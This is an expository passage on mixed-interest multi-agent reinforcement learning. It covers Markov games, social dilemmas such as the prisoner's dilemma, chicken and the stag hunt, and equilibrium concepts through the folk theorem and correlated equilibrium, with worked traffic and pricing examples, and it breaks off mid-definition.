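# Mixed-interest multi-agent reinforcement learning: models, equilibria and experiments in trading, traffic and games

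## What does it mean for learning agents to have mixed interests?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives its own reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and training adjusts its behaviour to raise that number. In this field, an agent's "interests" are just its rewards. Agents are in a mixed-interest game when their rewards are neither identical nor exactly opposed.

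Two shops sell the same kettle online, and each lets a program set its price. Both earn a good margin while both prices stay high. But the shop that charges slightly less takes most of the customers, and if both keep cutting prices, neither earns much.

Two drivers meet where two lanes merge into one. Both want to avoid a collision, but each would rather go first, because the one who brakes loses a few seconds.

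Three people play for a prize of fixed size, and each secretly picks heads or tails. If all three picks match, they split the prize equally. If one pick differs, that player gets nothing and the other two get half each. Suppose the third player always picks heads. The first two can then raise their shares from a third to a half by both picking tails, but if only one of them does so, that player gets nothing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this game Matching.

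### How a single agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. For a self-driving car, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the actions would be steering, accelerating and braking. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the field's main textbook, describes a driving reward with a large penalty for any collision, smaller penalties for abrupt braking and frequent lane changes, and a bonus for short journeys. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find out by trying. An action with a poor immediate reward may lead to a state where much better rewards are available.

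The agent maximises its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ can change which policy is best. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a Mars rover must get back to base. A steep slope leads straight there, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or being wrecked (−10). On a longer route past two other sites, the rover loses a point for each site but has a smaller risk of getting stuck. With γ = 0.95, the long route is best, with an expected return of 4.1. With γ = 0.5, the distant reward is discounted so heavily that the slope is better, even though its expected return is 0.

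Q-learning is one of the two standard ways to learn a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 4. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and with α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 4.6, reaching 2.26. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring. Q-learning provably finds an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and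 the environment's rules stay the same.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy is a function with parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the basic formula for the direction in which to move the parameters:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

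Here J is the expected return and π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The agent tries actions and makes each one more probable in proportion to how well it turns out. Such a policy can choose randomly between actions, for example by braking half the time, whereas Q-learning ends up with whichever action has the highest estimated value. That matters in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an observant opponent can beat any predictable choice.

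### From shared rewards to opposed ones

With several agents, rewards and the next state depend on all the agents' actions together (the formal model is a Markov game). At one extreme, all agents receive the same reward, like warehouse robots that each score a point whenever any of them completes an order. At the other, two agents' rewards always sum to zero, as in chess. General-sum games place no restriction on how the rewards relate, and mixed-interest games are the general-sum games that fall at neither extreme.

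Quite small changes to the rewards can move a game along this range. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players care only about winning, so each will pass when that is the best way to score. If whoever scores also gets a bonus, a player may shoot when a pass would have been better, although the bonus is still roughly aligned with the team's aim. If a rival manager offers far more money to the first player to score an own goal, each player's interest conflicts completely with the team's.

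Agents' interests are rarely exactly opposed. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found very few in which the players' total payoff was close to constant. Random games are not a representative sample of real encounters, but exact opposition requires the payoffs to add up to the same total in every possible outcome, which seldom happens in everyday situations. Albrecht and colleagues class driving as mixed, and also electronic trading, because a buyer and a seller must agree on a price before either gains anything. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that most real interactions are mixed, and that getting better at zero-sum games is therefore unlikely to produce mutual benefit.

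Zero-sum games with three or more players also involve mixed interests. When two players share a fixed total, one gains what the other loses, but with three, a fixed total means only that any two together gain what the third loses. In Matching, the three shares always add up to one prize, so subtracting a third of the prize from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. The first two players can raise their combined share from two thirds to the whole prize. This makes them allies against the third, though each takes a risk by relying on the other.

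### Three games with two actions each

Much of the theory starts from three games in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken come from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and those for the stag hunt come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

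| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The kettle shops' situation is like the prisoner's dilemma, where keeping the price high is cooperating and cutting it is defecting. The merge is a game of chicken, where giving way is cooperating and the cars crash if neither gives way. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A joint project that fails unless both firms invest has the same structure.

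Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues call such a game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- R > P: both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
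- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed, since a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S fear, since a player who expects defection does better to defect as well. Chicken involves only greed, the stag hunt involves only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma involves both. The third condition is the least settled. Hughes and colleagues treat it as optional and call a dilemma that meets it strict. If the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma were 7 instead of 5, two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, and it would no longer be clear what should count as cooperating.

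They also used the conditions to look for social dilemmas in three-player zero-sum games. Once the third player's policy is fixed, the other two face a two-player game. In Matching, with the third player always on heads, that game has R = T = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0, which makes it a dilemma driven only by fear. In 54% of 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions, two of the players faced a social dilemma under at least one of eleven policies for the third. Only 12% of those were strict.

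### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a policy that earns the highest return against the other agents' given policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

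In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore the best response to either choice, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

In chicken, the best response is to do the opposite of the co-player. That gives two equilibria, one for each car going first, and each car earns more when it is the one that goes first. In a third equilibrium, each car gives way with probability one half. Against such a co-player, giving way earns an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and pressing on earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so neither choice is better. In this equilibrium, both cars press on and crash in a quarter of encounters.

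The stag hunt rewards players for making the same choice. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both prefer the first, but hunting stag is the better choice for one player only if the other is more likely than not to hunt stag. If each hunts stag with probability one half, the two choices tie, which gives a third equilibrium. So an equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and when a game has several, the definition gives no way to choose between them. Some other solution concepts let players coordinate using a shared signal.

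### Learning while others learn

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. For example, if a hunter's partner goes for the stag with probability p, the hunter earns 4p on average from hunting stag and 1 + 2p from hunting hare. At p = 0.8, stag is the better choice, by 3.2 to 2.6. If the partner's learning brings p down to 0.3, hare is better, by 1.6 to 1.2. The hunter's old estimates are now wrong even though the rules of the game have not changed, and as the hunter adapts, the partner's estimates become wrong too. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it means that the convergence proof for Q-learning, which assumes a fixed environment, no longer applies.

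Early mistakes can also reinforce themselves. Albrecht and colleagues use a stag hunt in which two hare hunters get 2 each instead of 1. Both agents act roughly at random at the start of training, so hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.5. Both drift towards hare, which lowers the expected reward for stag even further. Hughes and colleagues found a similar effect in Matching when they trained two policy-gradient learners against a third player that never changed its pick. Unless the two learners began exactly at the winning alliance, both ended up copying the third player, and each got a third of the prize. Copying never earns less than the alliance move, whatever the other learner does, so each learner's gradient leads away from the alliance.

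Independent learning can still work well. Albrecht and colleagues tested it on an 11-by-11 grid where two agents collected two items, one of which they had to collect together. Independent Q-learners learned the task faster than a central learner that chose both agents' actions, because each had 6 actions to explore per state while the central learner had 36 combinations. Both methods reached the best joint policy. However, the agents competed only for the small item, so the conflict was mild. Leibo and colleagues want to describe what self-interested learners do rather than design better ones, so they accept non-stationarity as a real feature of the world they are modelling.

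Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. (Some authors use the term for any training in which all agents run the same algorithm.) It suits two-player zero-sum games, where the agent learns to exploit its own weaknesses and then to remove them. TD-Gammon, an early success from the 1990s, reached champion level at backgammon this way. In a mixed-interest game, a copy is a poor substitute for an unfamiliar agent. Two copies trained on the stag hunt may learn to hunt stag every time, and then get nothing when paired with a partner that learned to hunt hare. In chicken, two copies of one policy cannot arrange for one to yield and the other to go unless they observe something that distinguishes them.

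### Why methods for the pure cases fall short

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a policy that guarantees them the value of the game against any opponent. A chess program can in principle aim for that guarantee and ignore who its opponent is. When interests are mixed, the same caution can leave both players worse off. The safest choice is to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and to hunt hare in the stag hunt, and each guarantees a payoff of 1. Two cautious players therefore get 1 each, when cooperation would have given them 3 or 4. Chicken is an exception, because giving way is the safe choice and two cautious drivers get 3 each, but this lasts only until one of them learns that the other always gives way.

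Another shortcut when agents have identical rewards is to train one central policy that picks everyone's actions for the highest total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, this policy would have both players cooperate, for a total of 6. Either player could then gain 2 by defecting alone, leaving the other with 0. Albrecht and colleagues point out that there may be no way to combine the agents' rewards into a single number that leads a central learner to an equilibrium. Separate shops, or cars from rival makers, also have no central policy to follow.

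Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe a traffic situation in which a driver can go wrong by trusting another driver too little or too much. Car A wants to cross several busy lanes. Car B is willing to make room, but only if A will keep moving and not settle in B's lane. If B's driver assumes the worst and closes the gap, A stays stuck and no one benefits. But a driver who assumes the best may end up crawling along behind A. B needs a way to tell whether A will keep moving, or to give A a reason to do so. More generally, Du and colleagues say that an agent should cooperate with partners who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. Self-interested agents seldom learn to do this unaided. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Lee and colleagues note, they often converge to mutual defection.

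## How is a situation with partly shared interests written as a model?

The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt each involve a single choice, but driving and trading go on for many steps, and what an agent does now changes the situation it faces next. The standard model for such repeated decisions is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Shapley (1953) introduced it for two players in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game. Michael Littman brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994 with a form of Q-learning for zero-sum games.

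A Markov game with N agents consists of:

- S, the set of states.
- A_i, the set of actions open to agent i.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), the transition function. It gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to a_N in state s.
- r_i(s, a₁, …, a_N), the reward function of agent i. Each agent has its own.
- γ, the discount factor.

Each agent i looks for a policy π_i(a_i | s) that maximises its own expected return. That return depends on every agent's policy, because r_i and P both depend on all the agents' actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The model reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning when there is only one agent, and to a payoff table when there is only one state and one step.

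### A merge between two cars

In a small merging example, cars 1 and 2 reach the point where two lanes become one. The model has four states: the cars are level, car 1 is ahead, car 2 is ahead, or the encounter is over. Each car can press on or give way, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Car 1 | Car 2 | Rewards (car 1, car 2) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | gives way | gives way | 0, 0 | 1 ahead or 2 ahead, even odds |
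| Level | presses on | gives way | 0, −1 | 1 ahead |
| Level | gives way | presses on | −1, 0 | 2 ahead |
| Level | presses on | presses on | −10, −10 (crash) or −1, −1 (both brake), even odds | over after a crash, otherwise level |
| 1 ahead | either | either | 0, −1 | over |
| 2 ahead | either | either | −1, 0 | over |

A car that gives way to one pressing on receives a reward of −1 for braking hard and another −1 a step later for waiting behind it. Its return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, while the other car loses nothing. If both give way, each has an even chance of ending up behind, so each car's expected return is 0.9 × ½ × (−1) = −0.45. If both always press on, the return v satisfies v = ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−1 + 0.9v), which gives v = −10, so the four outcomes have the structure of chicken.

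Whether the cars are rivals depends only on how r₁ and r₂ are related, not on the states, actions or transitions. If each car instead received r₁ + r₂, the cars would be a team, and both would give way, for a total of −0.9. If car 1 received r₁ − r₂ and car 2 received r₂ − r₁, the game would be zero-sum, and both would press on, because a crash hurts them equally and so leaves neither worse off relative to the other.

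### What each agent can see

Agents seldom see the whole state. A partially observable Markov game therefore adds an observation function O(s, i), which gives what agent i sees in state s. The agent's policy depends on this observation instead of on s. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses grid games in which each agent sees a 15-by-15-square window around itself. At the merge, the state might include the condition of each car's brakes, with each car observing only its own. Car 1 would then have to act the same way whether or not car 2 could stop in time, unless earlier observations gave it a clue. Du and colleagues note that most research on mixed-interest games uses the partially observed version.

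### Measuring how far interests agree

*Game Harmony* (Zizzo, 2000) proposes measuring how well two players' interests agree by the correlation between their payoffs across all outcomes of the game. The correlation is +1 when the payoffs rise and fall together and −1 when the game is zero-sum. The payoffs need not be equal for the correlation to be +1; one player could always get twice what the other gets.

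For the three games in the previous section, the correlation is −0.69 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.1 in both chicken and the stag hunt. Zizzo counts every outcome, not just the equilibria, because both players get the same payoff in the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so counting that alone would hide the conflict between them. With more than two players, the measure is the average correlation over all pairs, and its lowest possible value rises above −1. For example, Matching, the three-player game in which any two players can team up against the third, is zero-sum, but the correlation for each pair is only −0.5.

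Such measures can partly predict how often people cooperate. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, Zizzo and Tan found that simple regressions could explain around half of the variance in average cooperation rates in their experiments, at least for games where one of their measures, a similarity index, was valid.

A high correlation does not rule out a dilemma, though. At the merge it is about 0.95, because the return of −10 when both cars press on far outweighs the other returns, yet each car would still rather press on if the other gives way. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use a measure that works for any number of agents. It compares each agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group, giving more weight to agents with more at stake, and a score of 1 means identical preferences. They prove the stronger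 result that a game can score arbitrarily close to 1 even though its only equilibrium loses nearly all the available welfare.

### Common and competitive parts

A single number cannot show where in a game the conflict lies. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split the game itself in two. If A and B are the two players' payoff tables, then

(A, B) = ( (A+B)/2, (A+B)/2 ) + ( (A−B)/2, (B−A)/2 )

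The first term is a team game in which both players get the average payoff. The second is a zero-sum game over the difference between their payoffs. Every two-player game has exactly one such split. The table gives the common part and the first player's competitive part for each of the three games; the second player's competitive part has the opposite sign.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma: common | competitive | Chicken: common | competitive | Stag hunt: common | competitive |
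|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the common part of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is better by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. In the competitive part, defecting is better by 2.5 in both cases. The competitive advantage is larger each time, so defecting is the best response to either action.

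Chicken and the stag hunt have the same competitive part, in which defecting gains a player 1.5. In chicken, cooperating adds only 0.5 to the common part if the other player cooperates, but 2.5 if the other defects, because it then prevents the crash. In the stag hunt, cooperating adds 2.5 if the other player cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. A player therefore does best to do the opposite of the other in chicken and the same as the other in the stag hunt, even though the two games have the same correlation.

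(Another standard split, described in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025), separates a potential game, in which one function captures everyone's incentives, from a harmonic game, in which the players' incentives pull against each other.)

Kalai and Kalai also use the split to work out a fair deal. Their cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, starts with the highest payoff in the common part, then adds the minimax value of the competitive part for one player and subtracts it for the other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest,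 at $680, if vendor 1 went to the beach and vendor 2 to the airport, but vendor 2 would then earn only $80. The highest common payoff is $340 and the competitive part is worth $100 to vendor 1, so the coco value is $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. They can reach it if vendor 1 takes the beach, vendor 2 takes the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160.

The deal depends on that payment and on an agreement that vendor 1 cannot break after a day at the beach. Both vendors must also value money in the same way and be risk-neutral. Even then, a player may get less from the coco value than from some equilibrium. In chicken, the coco value gives each driver 3, but the driver who goes first in an equilibrium gets 4.

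With more than two players, the split still works, but the value is harder to derive. Kalai and Kalai (2010) point out in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* that zero-sum games with more than two players have no simple minimax value. In Matching, what a player can secure depends on who allies with whom. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) addresses this by setting each possible coalition against everyone outside it and combining the results, though the number of coalitions doubles with each added player.

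### Social dilemmas that take many steps

In a Markov game, no single action need count as cooperating. A car that gives way once may be polite or may just have been slow. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies, Π^C for cooperation and Π^D for defection, that have no policy in common. Take one policy from each set and compute four expected returns from a state s:

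- R(s), when both agents use the cooperative policy.
- P(s), when both use the defecting policy.
- S(s) and T(s), when one agent cooperates and the other defects. S(s) is the cooperator's return and T(s) the defector's.

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some state, these returns satisfy the same four conditions as in a one-shot social dilemma. The merge satisfies them when the cars start level, with cooperation defined as always giving way and defection as always pressing on. The returns are then R = −0.45, P = −10, S = −1.9 and T = 0. Mutual cooperation gives a higher return than mutual defection (R > P) or cooperating alone (R > S), and 2R = −0.9 is greater than T + S = −1.9. The temptation to defect is greed, because T > R.

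Cooperation is usually a matter of degree, so Leibo and colleagues sort policies by choosing a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and the rest belong to neither set. Different thresholds can give different returns, and so change how the same game is classified. The four numbers in the payoff table also leave out much about the game. Many Markov games can produce the same table, although cooperation may be much harder to learn in some than in others.

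### From two players to many

With five players, a payoff table has five dimensions. Hughes and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, which needs only two curves. It plots a player's return from cooperating, C(k), and from defecting, D(k), against k, the number of other players who cooperate. They define an N-player game as a sequential social dilemma if mutual cooperation pays a player more than mutual defection, C(N−1) > D(0), and more than cooperating alone, C(N−1) > C(0). Defecting must also pay more than cooperating when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both. They drop the condition about taking turns.

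Suppose five farmers share an irrigation channel. Each farmer who cleans it gives up 2 units of payoff and adds 1 unit to the payoff of all five farmers. In a second version, each farmer who cleans still gives up 2 units, but the channel works only if at least three farmers clean it, and then all five gain 4 units.

| Other farmers who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: clean | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
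| Version 1: don't clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Version 2: clean | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Version 2: don't clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first version is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. Each farmer always gets 1 more by not cleaning, although everyone would get 3 if all cleaned and 0 if nobody did. In the second version, a farmer does better by cleaning when exactly two others clean. This adds equilibria in which three farmers clean and the other two benefit without cleaning, but nobody cleaning is still an equilibrium.

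Nobody can work out these curves by hand for a complex game, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them by training agents in environments modified to force them to cooperate or defect. In the game Cleanup, for instance, they made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small group reward.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which cooperating means giving up some reward to provide something that everyone shares. Agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing if waste fills a distant aquifer, and an agent that goes to clean it leaves the apples to others. The same paper's other game, Harvest, is a commons dilemma, in which cooperating means holding back, so an agent that does nothing is cooperating, whereas in Cleanup it would be free-riding. Apples in Harvest grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents have picked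 every apple in it. In both games defecting brings an immediate reward and the damage comes later, which is why Hughes and colleagues call them intertemporal dilemmas.

### What the modeller decides

The rewards in a model may represent what someone wants, or they may just be numbers that a designer chose for training. At the merge, changing the crash penalty from 10 to 1 raises each car's return from −10 to about −1.8 when both press on. That is slightly better than the −1.9 a car gets from giving way alone, so the game changes from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, even though the passengers feel the same about crashing as before.

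Sourbut and colleagues separate the machines' interests from those of the people they act for by writing two games with the same actions, one with each group's payoffs. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. Each car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. A passenger may prefer the view, so two cars that coordinate perfectly on their own payoffs can still serve their passengers badly. Some agents also train on a reward that adds a concern for others to the environment's reward, and then it matters which of the two rewards a claim about "mixed interests" refers to.

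The model lists r₁ and r₂ together, but the agents may not be able to see both. An independent learner observes only its own reward, while Hughes and colleagues let inequality-averse agents observe a running total of every player's recent rewards. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but a real shop usually can't see a rival's profits, even when it can see the rival's prices.

Agents in a Markov game can talk, pay each other or make promises only if the model gives them a way to do so. Kalai and Kalai give an example in which player 1 can give up $1 so that player 2 gains $101. Without payments, player 1 does nothing and both get $0. If player 2 can make a binding promise to pay $51 in return, both end up with $50. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) shows how to write such deals into a game as extra actions. Each player proposes a joint action and a payment, and names a fallback action.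 If the proposals match, a trusted third party enforces the deal. Otherwise, both play their fallbacks. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes another device, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing an action. This can make cooperation possible even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Sourbut and colleagues point out that adding such options changes the game. If players can make binding commitments, they are not in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the only rational choice is to defect. Sourbut and colleagues therefore also propose a way to measure cooperation without changing the game, by how far the agents get from the welfare of the worst equilibrium towards the best achievable welfare, whatever means they use.

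## What counts as a solution when interests are mixed?

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same return in every Nash equilibrium. The policies are also interchangeable, so if the two players pick theirs from different equilibria, the pair is still an equilibrium. Each player can therefore work out a policy alone, using any equilibrium.

Chicken has three equilibria, with payoffs of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2), and policies from different equilibria can't be safely combined. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they crash and get 0 each. Policies can't be safely combined across equilibria in the stag hunt either, and both hunters are worse off in the hare equilibrium than in the stag equilibrium.

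Game theorists call the choice between equilibria the equilibrium selection problem. One rule is to pick the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone, and another is to pick the one that is safest when players are unsure of each other. These rules can give different answers. In the version of the stag hunt where two hare hunters get 2 each, the first rule selects stag and the second selects hare, because stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it with probability above 2/3. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, point out that a selection rule works only if all the players know that all of them use it, and the theory doesn't explain how they come to know this. If the players' expectations aren't coordinated, their play may not match any equilibrium.

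Even when a game has only one equilibrium, it is not obvious why anyone would play it. In a two-player game, each player should play their equilibrium strategy only if the other will. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, calls this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

An approximate equilibrium can give agents much lower rewards than an exact one. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 chooses A or B and agent 2 chooses C or D. The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C), where each agent gets 100. At (B, D), each gets 1. Agent 1 would lose by switching alone, and agent 2 would gain only 1, so (B, D) is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1.

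### Threats and states

Suppose car 2 in chicken can see what car 1 does before choosing, and its policy is to press on regardless. Car 1's best response is to give way, so car 1 gets 1 and car 2 gets 4. This is a Nash equilibrium, but car 2's threat to press on regardless is not credible, because if car 1 pressed on, car 2 would get 0 by crashing and 1 by giving way.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes such threats. Each policy must be a best response after every possible history h, including histories that the equilibrium itself never produces:

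U_i(π_i, π_−i | h) ≥ U_i(π_i′, π_−i | h) for every agent i, policy π_i′ and history h.

Here π_−i stands for the policies of all agents except i. In the example, only the equilibrium in which car 1 goes first remains. The concept assumes that agents can work out what everyone would do in situations that never arise.

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, policies depend only on the current state, and each is a best response from every state:

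V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(s; π_i′, π_−i) for every agent i, policy π_i′ and state s.

The merge from the previous section has three such equilibria. In two of them, one car always goes first, and the returns are 0 and −1.9. In the third, when the cars are level, each gives way about 90% of the time, and each car's expected return is about −0.60. That is a little worse than the −0.45 each would get if both always gave way.

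Markov perfect equilibrium requires agents to remember less, but the equilibria depend heavily on how the state is defined. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a Markov policy cannot respond to what happened earlier, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium is to defect in every round. If the state includes the previous round's actions, agents can reward and punish each other, and cooperation can become an equilibrium.

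### When threats sustain cooperation

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and no round is known to be the last. Each uses a policy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who always cooperates gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

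Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 1/2. In general, the condition is γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. If the players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

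The folk theorem generalises this result. It got its name because game theorists knew the idea before anyone wrote it down formally. Define agent i's minmax value as the lowest return to which the other agents can hold it:

v_i = min over π_−i of max over π_i of U_i(π_i, π_−i).

Roughly, the theorem is that if some joint policy can produce a set of returns that gives each agent more than its minmax value, and the agents are patient enough, then some equilibrium of the repeated game also produces those returns. The exact conditions differ between versions.

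In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax value is 1 per round, so mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do many unfair arrangements. For example, player 1 could defect in three of every five rounds while player 2 cooperates, with both cooperating in the other two. On average player 1 gets 4.2 and player 2 gets 1.2. Player 2 still does better than under permanent defection, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain this pattern. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also adds many other equilibria, which makes the selection problem much worse.

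A punishment is credible if the agents who must carry it out would do so after a defection. Grim trigger is credible because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. James Friedman used this idea in 1971 to show that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than some equilibrium of the one-shot game, by threatening to switch to that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. This punishment can be no harsher than the one-shot equilibrium. Holding a defector to its minmax value may be harsher, but it can hurt the punishers so much that they would rather not carry it out.

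Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s how to make harsher punishments credible. Suppose the two kettle shops have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but can also sell below cost. If both do, each loses 2. If only one does, it loses 4 and the other gets 0. The shops keep prices high, but after any departure from the plan, both sell below cost for one round and then return to high prices. If a shop refuses to take part in the punishment, the punishment is repeated in the next round.

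Undercutting gains a shop 2 now (5 instead of 3) and costs it 5 in the next round (−2 instead of 3). Refusing to join the punishment also saves 2 now and costs 5 in the next round. Neither is profitable if 5γ ≥ 2, or γ ≥ 0.4, so this plan can sustain high prices at discount factors where grim trigger fails. It also recovers from accidental defections, whereas grim trigger ends cooperation for good after about 50 rounds on average if each player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. Researchers look for a short price war followed by a recovery as one sign of collusion in pricing algorithms.

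### Shared signals

Drivers at a real junction can use a traffic light. If it lets each driver go first half the time, each gets an average payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where both drivers choose at random.

A signal that shows each driver only its own instruction can do better still. It picks one of three outcomes with probability 1/3 each: both give way, only driver 1 goes, or only driver 2 goes. Each driver's expected payoff is (3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. A driver who receives "go" knows that the other received "give way", so obeying gives 4 and disobeying gives 3. For a driver who receives "give way", the other is equally likely to have received either instruction. Giving way then has an expected payoff of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going has (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. If both drivers received "give way" more often,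 each would gain by disobeying that instruction. No other signal that both drivers would obey gives a higher total payoff. The instructions must be private because a driver who learned that both had received "give way" would go.

This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974. A distribution p over joint actions qualifies if, for every agent i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative a_i′,

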